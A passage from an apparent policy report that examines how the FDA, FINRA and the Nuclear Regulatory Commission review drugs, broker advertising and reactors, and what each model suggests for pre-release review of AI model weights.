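At first, the number of reviewers fell less than those figures suggest. By the FDA's count, staff time in the Office of New Drugs fell by less than 2% between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Hiring fell more sharply, and in 2025 the agency filled 24 of the new posts promised under the current fee agreement, compared with 100 the year before. That September it was still meeting 8 of its 10 review goals, but most of the year's applications were not yet due. These totals also don't measure reviewers' experience, which matters because the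 work depends on having seen many earlier applications.

### Trade secrets and refusal letters

Drug companies give the FDA their manufacturing methods, unpublished trial results and plans. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, and the agency normally won't even confirm that it is reviewing a drug unless the company has already made this public. After approving a drug, it publishes much of its reviewers' reasoning with the secrets blacked out. If a manufacturing file leaked, a rival would still need a factory and its own approval to sell the drug in the United States, whereas leaked model weights would be ready to run.

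Until 2025, the FDA generally kept its refusal letters confidential, so the public had to rely on what companies chose to disclose. In *Comparison of Content of FDA Letters Not Approving Applications for New Drugs and Associated Public Announcements From Sponsors*, Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, compared 61 letters sent between 2008 and 2013 with the companies' press releases. Companies issued no release for 11 of the letters, and the releases mentioned only 14% of the letters' 687 statements about what was wrong. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching releases mentioned this.

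In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 old refusal letters for drugs it later approved. In September it released 89 more, including letters about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly. It appears to have since paused these disclosures (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). Companies dislike publication because competitors can learn from the letters. But without the letters, competitors may repeat a failed drug's mistakes on new patients, and outsiders can't judge whether the FDA is too strict.

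### What the trials missed

Vioxx was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. To confirm this, Merck ran a trial in about 8,000 patients with arthritis, comparing Vioxx with naproxen, an older drug. The results arrived in March 2000, ten months after the FDA approved Vioxx. Vioxx did cause fewer stomach problems, but 0.4% of the patients who took it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen must protect the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them.

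The FDA could not then order a company to change a label, so it negotiated with Merck, and the label did not describe the heart risk until April 2002. A trial of whether Vioxx prevents growths in the colon later showed by accident that the drug raised the risk. Among 2,586 patients, 46 of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it. *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death in Patients Treated With Cyclo-oxygenase 2 Selective and Non-selective Non-steroidal Anti-inflammatory Drugs* (Graham et al., 2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. David Graham worked for the FDA, and his superiors disputed his figures.

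The 5,000 patients in the original Vioxx application had shown no clear increase in heart attacks, but trials of that size can easily miss a rare harm. If none of 5,000 patients suffers a side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, at 95% confidence. Among 20 million users, that would mean about 12,000 cases. An increase in heart attacks is even harder to detect, because many people have them without taking the drug. The FDA's decision to approve Vioxx in 1999 is therefore debatable, but the agency was certainly slow to act between 2000 and 2004. In 2007 Congress gave it the power to order new warnings and studies.

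Late discoveries of this kind are common, though most are less serious. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety, new "boxed" warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA announcements of new risks. It found 123 such events, only 3 of them withdrawals, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). For those 71 drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

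Most of these events were not false approvals, since a new warning usually means the drug is still worth having but doctors should use it more carefully. Even so, the FDA had missed something important about nearly a third of the drugs, after years of trials on a kind of product that scientists understand fairly well. Drugs with accelerated approval had about twice the rate of later safety events. The timing also means the voucher drugs, the first of which the FDA approved in December 2025, can't be judged on safety until around 2030.

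### Approvals just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) tested whether reviewers miss problems when they hurry to meet a deadline. After the FDA's review deadlines came into force, approvals bunched in the last weeks before them. Drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety, and 4.4 times the odds of a later boxed warning, compared with drugs approved at any other time. The first estimate was very uncertain because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

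FDA staff replied that Carpenter and his colleagues had some of the dates and safety outcomes wrong. The staff repeated the analysis with the agency's own records and found no significant difference. The researchers corrected their data, ran the analysis again and maintained that last-minute approvals were riskier.

A later study by Downing and colleagues partly supports Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn. Drugs that the FDA approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. Deadlines may not be the cause, because reviewers can finish the easy cases early, so the drugs left at the deadline may be the difficult ones. The same study found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, which would be odd if speed alone caused the harm. The evidence suggests that deadlines have a modest effect, probably smaller than Carpenter,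 Zucker and Avorn first reported. A regulator could reduce this effect by letting reviewers extend the deadline for hard cases. The FDA can already add three months when a company submits major new evidence late.

### Unfinished studies

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company answers a remaining question later, but companies do not always finish the follow-up studies, as happened with drugs approved in 2008. In 2022, the health department's inspector general examined accelerated approvals, where the missing study is the one meant to show that patients benefit at all. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* found that 104 of the 278 such approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original completion date.

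A company acting in good faith may still fail to finish a trial of a drug already on sale, because patients have little reason to risk receiving a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. But the company also has little to gain from the trial, which can only confirm claims it is already allowed to make or lead to the drug's withdrawal.

Even after a clear negative result, a drug can stay on the market for years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the findings, and the FDA didn't withdraw its approval until 2023. By then Congress had changed the law to let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

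### Does delay cost more lives than it saves?

Economists and doctors have argued since the 1970s that the FDA kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by stopping bad ones. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16 after Congress required proof of efficacy in 1962. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American patients, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

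Defenders of the FDA answered that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. Many of the lost drugs may not have been worth having. The FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had entered the market before the efficacy rule and found 1,051 ineffective. Practolol itself damaged the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. But the critics were right about beta-blockers as a class, since others reduced deaths after heart attacks and Americans had waited for them.

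The user-fee deadlines let researchers estimate the benefits and harms of faster review. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Using worst-case assumptions about drugs that companies submitted under the new deadlines and later withdrew for safety, they estimated that no more than 56,000 years were lost. The actual loss could be higher, because this figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Still, the estimated gain is much larger than the estimated loss, and the FDA achieved most of the gain by hiring more reviewers, without lowering the legal standard.

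The FDA's lag behind Europe has also largely disappeared. In *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (2012), Downing and colleagues compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found that the FDA's first review took a median of 303 days, against 366 at the European Medicines Agency. Most drugs that both agencies approved reached Americans first. Most of the remaining delay is the time companies need for trials, which often take most of a decade. Faster reviewers can't shorten the trials much, so a regulator that wanted drugs years earlier would have to accept less evidence.

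## What does filing a communication with FINRA achieve?

Brokerage firms can publish most of their advertisements without waiting for FINRA. They have to file only some of their material, and they publish nearly all of that before filing it, though investors may assume that FINRA approves everything a broker puts out. A firm that files gets a letter listing anything it needs to correct, and FINRA learns which firms it should watch more closely.

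FINRA is a private, not-for-profit organization supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Firms can't avoid FINRA's rules by declining to join, because virtually everyone who trades securities for a living has to be a member, as the law firm Sidley explains in its *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024).

### Who checks an advertisement, and when

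The main advertising rule is FINRA's Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*. Its strictest requirements cover retail communications, which are written or electronic materials that reach more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days.

When an established firm wants to advertise a mutual fund, a "registered principal" at the firm must first approve the advertisement. A principal is a supervisor who has passed a qualifying examination, and the examination has to suit the product. For example, FINRA explains in its answers to firms' questions that a principal qualified only in funds and variable insurance contracts can't approve material about a business development company, which resembles a fund but has a different legal status. The firm records the principal's name and the approval date. It can then run the advertisement immediately, but must file it with FINRA's Advertising Regulation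 Department within 10 business days of first use.

The firm would have to file earlier if it had created its own fund ranking for the advertisement, or if it were advertising security futures, which are contracts to trade shares later at a price fixed now. For one year after joining, a new member must file all its public media advertising before using it.

| Material | When the firm files it | What the firm must wait for |
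|---|---|---|
| Retail communications outside the categories below | Only if FINRA asks, as in a spot check | Its own principal's approval |
| Advertisements for particular funds and some other products | Within 10 business days after first use | Its own principal's approval |
| A new firm's advertising in public media | At least 10 business days before use | 10 business days |
| Fund advertisements with the firm's own rankings, and security futures | At least 10 business days before use | 10 business days and any changes that FINRA's staff require |
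| Options material for customers who have not yet received the standard risk document | At least 10 calendar days before use | Approval by FINRA's staff |

Each level has exceptions. For example, firms can post in interactive online forums without a principal's prior approval. They can also reuse an advertisement without filing it again if FINRA would consider any changes immaterial, such as a new colour scheme.

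FINRA can also order an established firm to file in advance if it has broken the advertising rules. Under *9551. Failure to Comply with Public Communication Standards*, FINRA staff send the firm a notice stating the specific grounds and facts. The order takes effect 21 days later, unless the firm asks for a hearing first. The firm can later ask FINRA to relax or end the requirement for good cause.

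The last row of the table comes from a separate rule, FINRA's *2220. Options Communications*. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price, and customers are supposed to receive a standard document on the risks. FINRA's *What and When to File with Advertising Regulation* instructs firms to "wait for FINRA staff approval" before using advertising that reaches customers ahead of that document. If the staff disapprove, the firm has to resubmit the material and get approval before using it. This is the closest FINRA's advertising rules come to an approval regime, though they require no tests. FINRA's strictest review therefore applies to material that may describe options only in general terms and can't recommend anything, name a particular security or give performance figures.

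### What the reviewers look for

An advertisement must be fair and balanced and give investors a sound basis for judging the facts. The firm can't make false, exaggerated or misleading claims, or leave out a fact if the omission would mislead. FINRA's reviewers apply these standards to the advertisement and don't decide whether the investment is good, whereas the FDA judges the drug itself. A FINRA-style review of an AI release would examine the developer's written claims about the model, so it could pass an accurate description of a model that helps people make weapons.

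The staff answer every filing with a letter. According to FINRA's *New and Pending Member Firms*, they generally tell the firm that the communication appears consistent with the applicable standards, needs revision, or shouldn't be used. After a favourable letter, the firm may print "Reviewed by FINRA" on the advertisement, but it can't imply that FINRA endorses or guarantees the investment, and the firm remains responsible for the content. A reviewer of AI models would need to impose a similar restriction, because users could easily take "reviewed" to mean "safe".

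The review mostly requires close reading and knowledge of securities. Reviewers look for misleading language, weak risk warnings and unfair presentation of past returns in anything from a fund fact sheet to a 90-minute podcast. They can ask for the fund's prospectus, and a firm that creates its own ranking has to send the data behind it. Unlike reviewers of model weights, they don't have to run experiments on a product whose abilities nobody fully knows.

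Secrecy is also a smaller problem than at the FDA. The firm plans to publish the advertisement anyway, so a leak would mostly spoil the timing of a launch. FINRA encrypts the letters it emails to firms still applying for membership. Encrypted email seems adequate for a brochure, but nobody should treat it as a precedent for protecting a frontier model's weights.

FINRA recently loosened its standard in one respect. Rule 2210 used to prohibit firms from projecting an investment's performance, with three exceptions, including price targets in research reports. FINRA (2026) proposed letting firms publish projections and target returns under certain conditions. Gayed (2026) reports in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing* that the SEC approved the change on 15 October 2026.

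### Turnaround and fees

FINRA's reviews have often taken longer than the 10 business days that Rule 2210 requires a new firm to wait between filing an advertisement and using it. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) gives the average review time for material filed before use as 40 business days in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 17 in 2025. The median in 2025 was 13 business days, so at least half of that year's reviews took longer than the required wait. The rule doesn't require the firm to hold the advertisement until FINRA's letter arrives, so the firm can publish at its own risk before the review is finished. When FINRA asked for views on its rules in 2025, it received comments on both the speed and the consistency of its reviews.

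A FINRA review costs $300 for the first 10 pages and $10 for each further page. For $600, plus $50 for each page after the first 10, a firm can ask to receive a letter within three business days, though the staff may decline the request. The FDA's fee for a drug application with clinical data is about 14,000 times FINRA's basic charge, a rough indication of how much less FINRA's reviewers do.

Until 2025, a firm that corrected an advertisement and wanted a letter without objections had to pay for a second filing, so FINRA collected more money when it found fault. FINRA's *Advertising Regulation* describes a trial, begun in July 2025, that let firms upload the corrected version without another fee. FINRA has since made this arrangement permanent.

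Members also pay for the rest of FINRA's work. FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* lists charges based on a firm's revenue, trading and number of representatives, and shows the basic review charge rising from $125 in 2024 to $300 in 2025. Like the FDA's drug reviewers, FINRA depends on money from the companies it regulates. Compulsory membership provides some protection, since a firm that dislikes a review letter can't take its fees to a more lenient regulator. The SEC also has to approve fee increases. Neither safeguard removes the conflict of interest, which would be worse for a regulator of AI developers if a few large companies paid most of its fees.

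### What the filings reveal

From 2023 to 2025, 593 firms sent FINRA about 177,000 retail communications that its rules required them to file, only 2.5% of them before first use. FINRA's notice gives the share that broke its rules, which includes communications with only technical violations.

| Filings, 2023–2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
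| Of these, from firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Of these, fund advertisements with the firm's own rankings | 1,315 | 13% |

A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it, so the last column also shows what principals missed. At new firms, 889 of the 1,295 communications they approved were flawed. The figures don't count the flawed communications that principals stopped, so in-house approval may still do a lot of good, but it is unreliable at firms with little experience.

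Filing after use also lets investors see misleading material before FINRA reviews it. About 17,000 of the communications that firms filed this way were noncompliant. In 2025 the staff took an average of 15 business days to review communications filed after use, so a firm that used its full 10 days to file could have a misleading advertisement in circulation for about five weeks before hearing from FINRA.

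FINRA cites the 69% rate as evidence that first-year review is useful. The comparison with established firms is a little unfair, because new members have to file all their public advertising while others file material on certain products. Following the same firms into their second year would show more convincingly whether the letters had taught them anything. Still, the gap is so large that inexperience probably explains much of it.

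New firms can also use up much of their supervised year before they advertise at all. The year starts when a firm joins, and half of the new firms that filed anything waited at least 114 business days to do so, which is nearly half a working year. In July 2026, FINRA proposed starting the year at the first filing instead, which would restore an older arrangement that its *Regulatory Notice 12-29* describes. FINRA had once considered letting new firms file after first use, but it kept the advance requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *No Break for New Broker-Dealers, FINRA Says* (2016).

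The same proposal would relax other parts of the rule. Firms with their own fund rankings could file after first use, since only 13% of those filings were noncompliant. More importantly, each firm would decide which retail communications need a principal's approval before use, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the author's qualifications and any history of problems. FINRA's main reasons are that social media has blurred its old categories and that AI can produce material faster than principals can comfortably approve it.

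### The crypto advertisements

In November 2022, FINRA began a special examination of how certain member firms promoted crypto assets to the public. FINRA (2024) reported that it had reviewed more than 500 communications and found potential substantive violations in about 70% of them. Some falsely suggested that crypto assets worked like cash. Others misled customers about whether the fund that protects clients of failed brokers would cover their crypto.

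The 70% doesn't describe broker advertising in general, because FINRA chose firms that were active in crypto. A handful of firms had also distributed most of the problem material. But the case exposes a gap in Rule 2210, which lists the products whose advertisements firms must file and doesn't include crypto assets themselves. A firm could often promote them without outside review unless it was new or had already been ordered to file in advance. FINRA took more than a year to publish its findings, and the examination didn't end until December 2025, with four formal enforcement actions.

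### Can a private body expel a firm?

A self-regulatory organization's strongest sanction is expulsion. Since firms need to belong to FINRA to trade securities, an expelled firm has to leave the business. Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm facing expulsion, argued in court that Congress couldn't give a private organization that much power.

The federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* in 2024. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can exercise governmental authority only if an accountable government agency can approve, reject or change what it does. The SEC can review FINRA's decisions, but an expulsion could take effect before that review. The court ordered FINRA not to expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, the court treated expulsion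 differently from other sanctions because it would force the firm to close its securities-trading business, which a later SEC decision couldn't reverse.

The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and it left FINRA's other powers in place. It suggests that if an industry body reviewed AI models, a government agency should confirm any decision that would put a developer out of business before the decision takes effect. Refusing a single release is less drastic, because the developer can still publish the weights if the agency overrules the refusal. The agency would have more reason to check approvals, because it couldn't reverse them once the weights were published.

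### Would a good record work for AI developers?

Under FINRA's rules, a firm can earn lighter supervision and later lose it. This lets reviewers spend more time on the firms that most need it, and the crypto examination suggests that a small number of firms cause much of the problem. An AI regulator with few qualified reviewers would have good reason to adopt the same arrangement.

But a firm builds its record partly by making mistakes in public. FINRA can deal with a misleading advertisement and then order the firm to file the next one in advance. If a developer's first bad release is a set of dangerous weights, closer supervision of its next model comes too late. The 21 days' notice before such an order takes effect would be especially unsuitable, because the developer could use that time to publish everything it had.

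A clean record is also weaker evidence about an AI developer than about a firm that files with FINRA. The median firm in FINRA's data filed eight communications in three years. If 69% of a firm's advertisements broke the rules, independently of one another, the firm would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of getting eight right in a row. A firm with a 10% rate would have a 43% chance, so FINRA can tell the two apart quickly. A developer whose models are dangerous 2% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, has an 85% chance of eight harmless releases, and one whose models are dangerous 10% of the time has a 43% chance. Eight clean releases therefore only double the odds that a developer is the safer one. Even this assumes that somebody would notice a dangerous release and trace the harm back to it.

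Rule 2210 also bases outside review more on whether the firm is new than on whether the product is, which is why an established firm could begin advertising crypto with so little of it. With AI, a new product is often a greater danger than a new developer. A developer that has published several harmless models may then train one with abilities that none of the others had.

Every developer of a model above some threshold of dangerous capability should face review before release, whatever its record. The record could still determine how much the reviewers check. If a developer's reported test results had always matched the reviewers' own, the reviewers might repeat fewer of its tests, and if it had concealed a bad result, they would repeat them all. Reviewers can gather this evidence before any weights are public. Below the threshold, something like FINRA's system seems reasonable, with new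 developers filing before release and experienced ones filing afterwards. The period of advance filing should start with a developer's first submission, so that it can't expire before the developer has submitted anything.

FINRA's requirement for a named, qualified approver inside the firm would carry over more easily. Microsoft's researchers released WizardLM 2 without a required test, and someone who had to sign for the release might have noticed the omission. FINRA wants to relax its requirement largely because firms now produce so much material, but a developer publishes few enough models for someone to sign for each one. The approver would still be the developer's employee, just as the engineers who certify parts of a plane can work for its maker. Principals at FINRA's new firms also approved hundreds of flawed advertisements. Outside reviewers would therefore have to check the dangerous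 models themselves.

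## How does the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license a reactor?

A company that wants to build a nuclear power plant has to explain in writing why the plant will be safe, and NRC engineers then spend a year or more looking for mistakes in the explanation. Under the oldest procedure, the NRC conducts this review twice, before construction and again before the plant runs. Reactors resemble model weights more closely than drugs or advertisements do, because escaped radioactive material, like released weights, can't be recalled, even if the NRC shuts down the reactor.

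### Three routes to a licence

The routes are named after parts of the federal regulations. Part 50 dates from 1956 and has two steps. The company first submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design and how the plant would cope with accidents. If the NRC is satisfied, it issues a construction permit. The design can still be partly unfinished, provided the company has a credible plan for settling the open safety questions before it completes the plant. Later the company applies for an operating licence with a final report on the plant as built.

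TerraPower is using this route to license a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. When the NRC authorized construction in March 2026, it said that its decision "does not constitute approval of the design", according to POWER Magazine's *A Historic First*. TerraPower expects to finish building the reactor in 2031.

By the time the regulator decides whether to grant an operating licence, the company may have spent billions, which makes it hard to refuse. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the construction permit for Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit whose safety the government's expert advisers had doubted. Justice William Douglas dissented, partly because he thought the money already invested would sway the later licensing decision in the applicant's favour. Fermi 1 later received its operating licence, and part of its core melted in 1966, though almost no radiation escaped.

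Money spent building a reactor can be wasted. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but local officials refused to help plan for an evacuation, and the owner never ran it commercially.

Under Part 52, which the NRC introduced in 1989, the main decisions come before construction. A reactor maker can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a power company can get a site approved separately. A combined licence then covers both construction and operation. It lists inspections and tests, with the results that the finished plant has to achieve. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had about 400 of these requirements, and the owner couldn't load fuel until the NRC agreed that the reactor had met them all. The company knows in advance what it will have to prove, but it may need the NRC's permission to change the design during construction.

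Part 53, in force since 29 April 2026, offers both licensing sequences and mainly changes the evidence a company must provide. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the older rules largely suit light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Companies with other designs had to seek exemptions from rules that didn't fit, and Kemmerer needed four. Under Part 53, a company can propose its own safety features and show with a risk analysis that they are good enough. NRC's *Part 53* notes that the new route drops the "single-failure criterion", which requires a plant's safety systems to work even if any one component fails. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), the company still can't rely on just one engineered feature, human action or procedure to handle the less standard accidents.

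| Route | Before construction | Before operation |
|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | Construction permit for a preliminary design | Operating licence for the plant as built |
| Part 52 | Combined licence, usually for a design the NRC has certified | NRC finding that the plant has passed the agreed tests |
| Part 53 | Either of these, with more freedom in how to show safety | The matching step from Part 50 or Part 52 |

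### What counts as safe enough

The Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC needs "reasonable assurance" of this before it grants a licence. Neither phrase means zero risk or has a numerical definition. The NRC cannot consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but it can when it considers requiring additional protection.

The phrase "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" is vague enough to accommodate very different policies. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its rule that plants keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable", and said the change would maintain that assurance (Rowe, 2026, *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*).

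Engineers therefore work with more specific tests. In the traditional approach, the company analyses a list of "design-basis accidents", such as the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, and assumes that one safety component also fails. It must show that the core would stay cool and that little radiation would reach the public. Part 53 keeps a dose limit for these accidents. Someone who spent two hours at the edge of the plant's exclusion area could receive no more than 25 rem, five times the normal annual limit for an American nuclear worker.

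### An event tree

Since the 1970s, engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely reactor accidents are. They identify the events that could start an accident, draw a tree of the ways each could develop, and multiply the probabilities along each branch.

Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time. If both fail, a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam can cool the core, but this pump fails 5% of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

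| After the plant loses outside power | Calculation | Times per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, the pump works | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.95 | 0.000019 | Safe |
| Both generators and the pump fail | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 0.000001 | Damaged |

If the generators fail independently, a power cut would cause core damage at this plant about once in a million years. But if a flood or a bad batch of fuel disables both generators in one power cut out of 500, the chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.24%, and core damage becomes six times as frequent. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami knocked out nearly all the plant's diesel generators together.

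A full assessment adds up thousands of branches, covering fires, earthquakes, broken pipes and human error. Engineers can then compare the total with the safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986. An accident at the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer. NRC staff translate these goals into annual risks of about 5 in 10 million for sudden death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

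In practice, engineers often use two simpler benchmarks. A reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years, and a large early release of radiation no more than once in 100,000. The power cuts in the example would account for 1% of the core-damage allowance, or 6% with the shared fault. If all of the roughly 95 American reactors just met that benchmark, the country could expect about one core-damage accident a century. The benchmarks are goals, so a plant that misses one isn't automatically breaking the law.

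### Staff, advisers and judges

The NRC's reviewers include specialists in reactor physics, metals, earthquakes and human error. They send the applicant written questions, audit its calculations and sometimes run their own computer models. TerraPower's application for its Kemmerer reactor was 14,000 pages long. The NRC also permanently stations inspectors at every operating plant, so its staff see how reactors behave after approval.

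The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts separate from the staff, provides a second review. During a House debate in July 2026, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez named two problems that the committee had identified on its own initiative: a cooling weakness in NuScale's small reactor and corrosion in Kairos Power's Hermes 2. Daily Energy Insider's *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing* (2026) describes the bill being debated, which would let the committee review applications only when the NRC asked. Its sponsor, Diana Harshbarger, wants the experts to concentrate on new safety issues. That is sensible for the tenth copy of a reactor, but the committee is supposed to find what the staff missed, so it shouldn't need the NRC's permission to review an application.

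People who live near a proposed plant can also challenge the application before a board of judges with legal and technical training. The law requires a hearing on a construction permit or combined licence even if nobody asks for one (Nuclear News, *House subcommittee OKs six nuclear permitting reform bills*, 2026). Another of the July bills would make these uncontested hearings optional. Representative Kim Schrier said these hearings had delayed three advanced-reactor applications that nobody opposed. In March 2026 the NRC proposed to finish contested evidentiary hearings within a few months.

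Applicants pay for the review by the hour. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists a full rate of $318 and a reduced rate of $148, available for advanced reactors since October 2025. The agency aims to review a good application to renew an old reactor's licence in under 14,000 hours. At the full rate that comes to as much as $4.5 million, slightly more than the FDA's fee for an application to sell a new drug.

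Hourly fees give the NRC less incentive to review applications slowly than critics suggest, because Congress sets the agency's budget and the agency has to recover nearly all of it from the industry. Extra hours on one application mostly reduce the annual fees that other companies pay. Hourly fees are still a problem for applicants, since a start-up can't know the size of the bill when it applies.

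### Trade secrets and public files

The NRC puts most of an application in a public online library, along with its own questions and conclusions. A company that wants to keep a trade secret out of the library has to justify the request in a sworn statement and supply a version with the secret blacked out. The NRC can reject the request.

Stricter rules cover "safeguards information", such as details of a plant's guards, alarms and vulnerable equipment. Only people who need it for their work and have passed a background check may read it. People challenging a licence can sometimes see protected documents if they promise a licensing board to keep them secret.

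A reviewer of weights could also publish the developer's main safety argument and keep back the results that would help an attacker.

### How long it takes, and what it costs

The American company NuScale applied for certification of its small reactor at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their safety review in August 2020, and the certification became final in early 2023. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work developing the information for the application. By the time the NRC issued the certification for a 50-megawatt module, NuScale had applied for approval of a 77-megawatt version. Its first customer, a group of Utah power companies, cancelled the project later in 2023 after the expected price of electricity rose by about half, and nobody has built the certified design.

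The agency now reviews applications considerably faster. In its own figures, it compares the planned schedule for each review with the time its staff took to do the safety work.

| Review | Planned schedule | Safety review |
|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, construction permit | 21 months | 18 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2, construction permit | 14 months | 10 months |
| NuScale's larger module, design approval | 24 months | 22 months |
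| TerraPower Kemmerer, construction permit | 27 months | 18 months |

The process takes longer for the applicant than these figures suggest. TerraPower applied for its Kemmerer construction permit in March 2024 after years of preliminary meetings. The NRC accepted the application for review that May, and the staff completed their safety evaluation in December 2025. The commission then held its hearing and authorized the permit in March 2026, two years after the application. The agency describes the review as nine months ahead of schedule, but the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* puts it at five months, counting to the final decision.

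In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It instructs the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an old one running. If the agency takes too long, it loses money because its hourly fees are capped. The order doesn't provide for a licence to take effect by default, so a delay doesn't put an unreviewed reactor into service.

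The NRC met an 18-month schedule for Long Mott, a plant that the chemical company Dow may build in Texas. But the permit it issued in November 2026 covers only construction, and Dow will need another licence to operate the reactors. Dow hasn't decided whether to build them, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

Officials expect Part 53 to bring approvals in 18 months or less and to cut the cost of an application by half or more, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The NRC had earlier estimated that the industry and the agency would together save $54 million to $68 million for a single applicant. The Kemmerer and Long Mott applications were both filed before Part 53 existed, so their reviews don't test these predictions.

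### Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse

The second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had an accident in March 1979, just over a year after it received its operating licence. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control room light showed that the valve had been signalled to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments led them to believe the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held nearly all the radiation, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

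Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the fault in time. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned that the same mistake could uncover the core at a plant running at higher power, but neither the company nor the NRC clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island. The licensing reviews had focused on large pipe breaks and much less on small faults that people could make worse. After the accident, the NRC required better training and control rooms.

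Davis-Besse came close to a serious accident in 2002. The previous year, other plants had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and NRC staff drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of December. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling in the spring. The two sides agreed on mid-February. When workers inspected the lid, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

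The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The staff had also used a probabilistic risk assessment to justify waiting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that the assessment had underestimated the risk, mainly because it left out corrosion of the lid. This kind of assessment can't account for failure sequences that its analysts leave out.

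Both plants had passed their licensing reviews before evidence of danger emerged during operation. The NRC could still order inspections, retrain operators and close reactors, but a reviewer of open weights could not shut down a model after its release.

### A refusal for missing information

In March 2020 a start-up called Oklo applied for a combined licence for Aurora, a very small reactor it wanted to build in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application for review and spent a year and a half asking questions. In January 2022 it refused the licence because Oklo hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and which parts of the plant were important for safety. The company was free to apply again.

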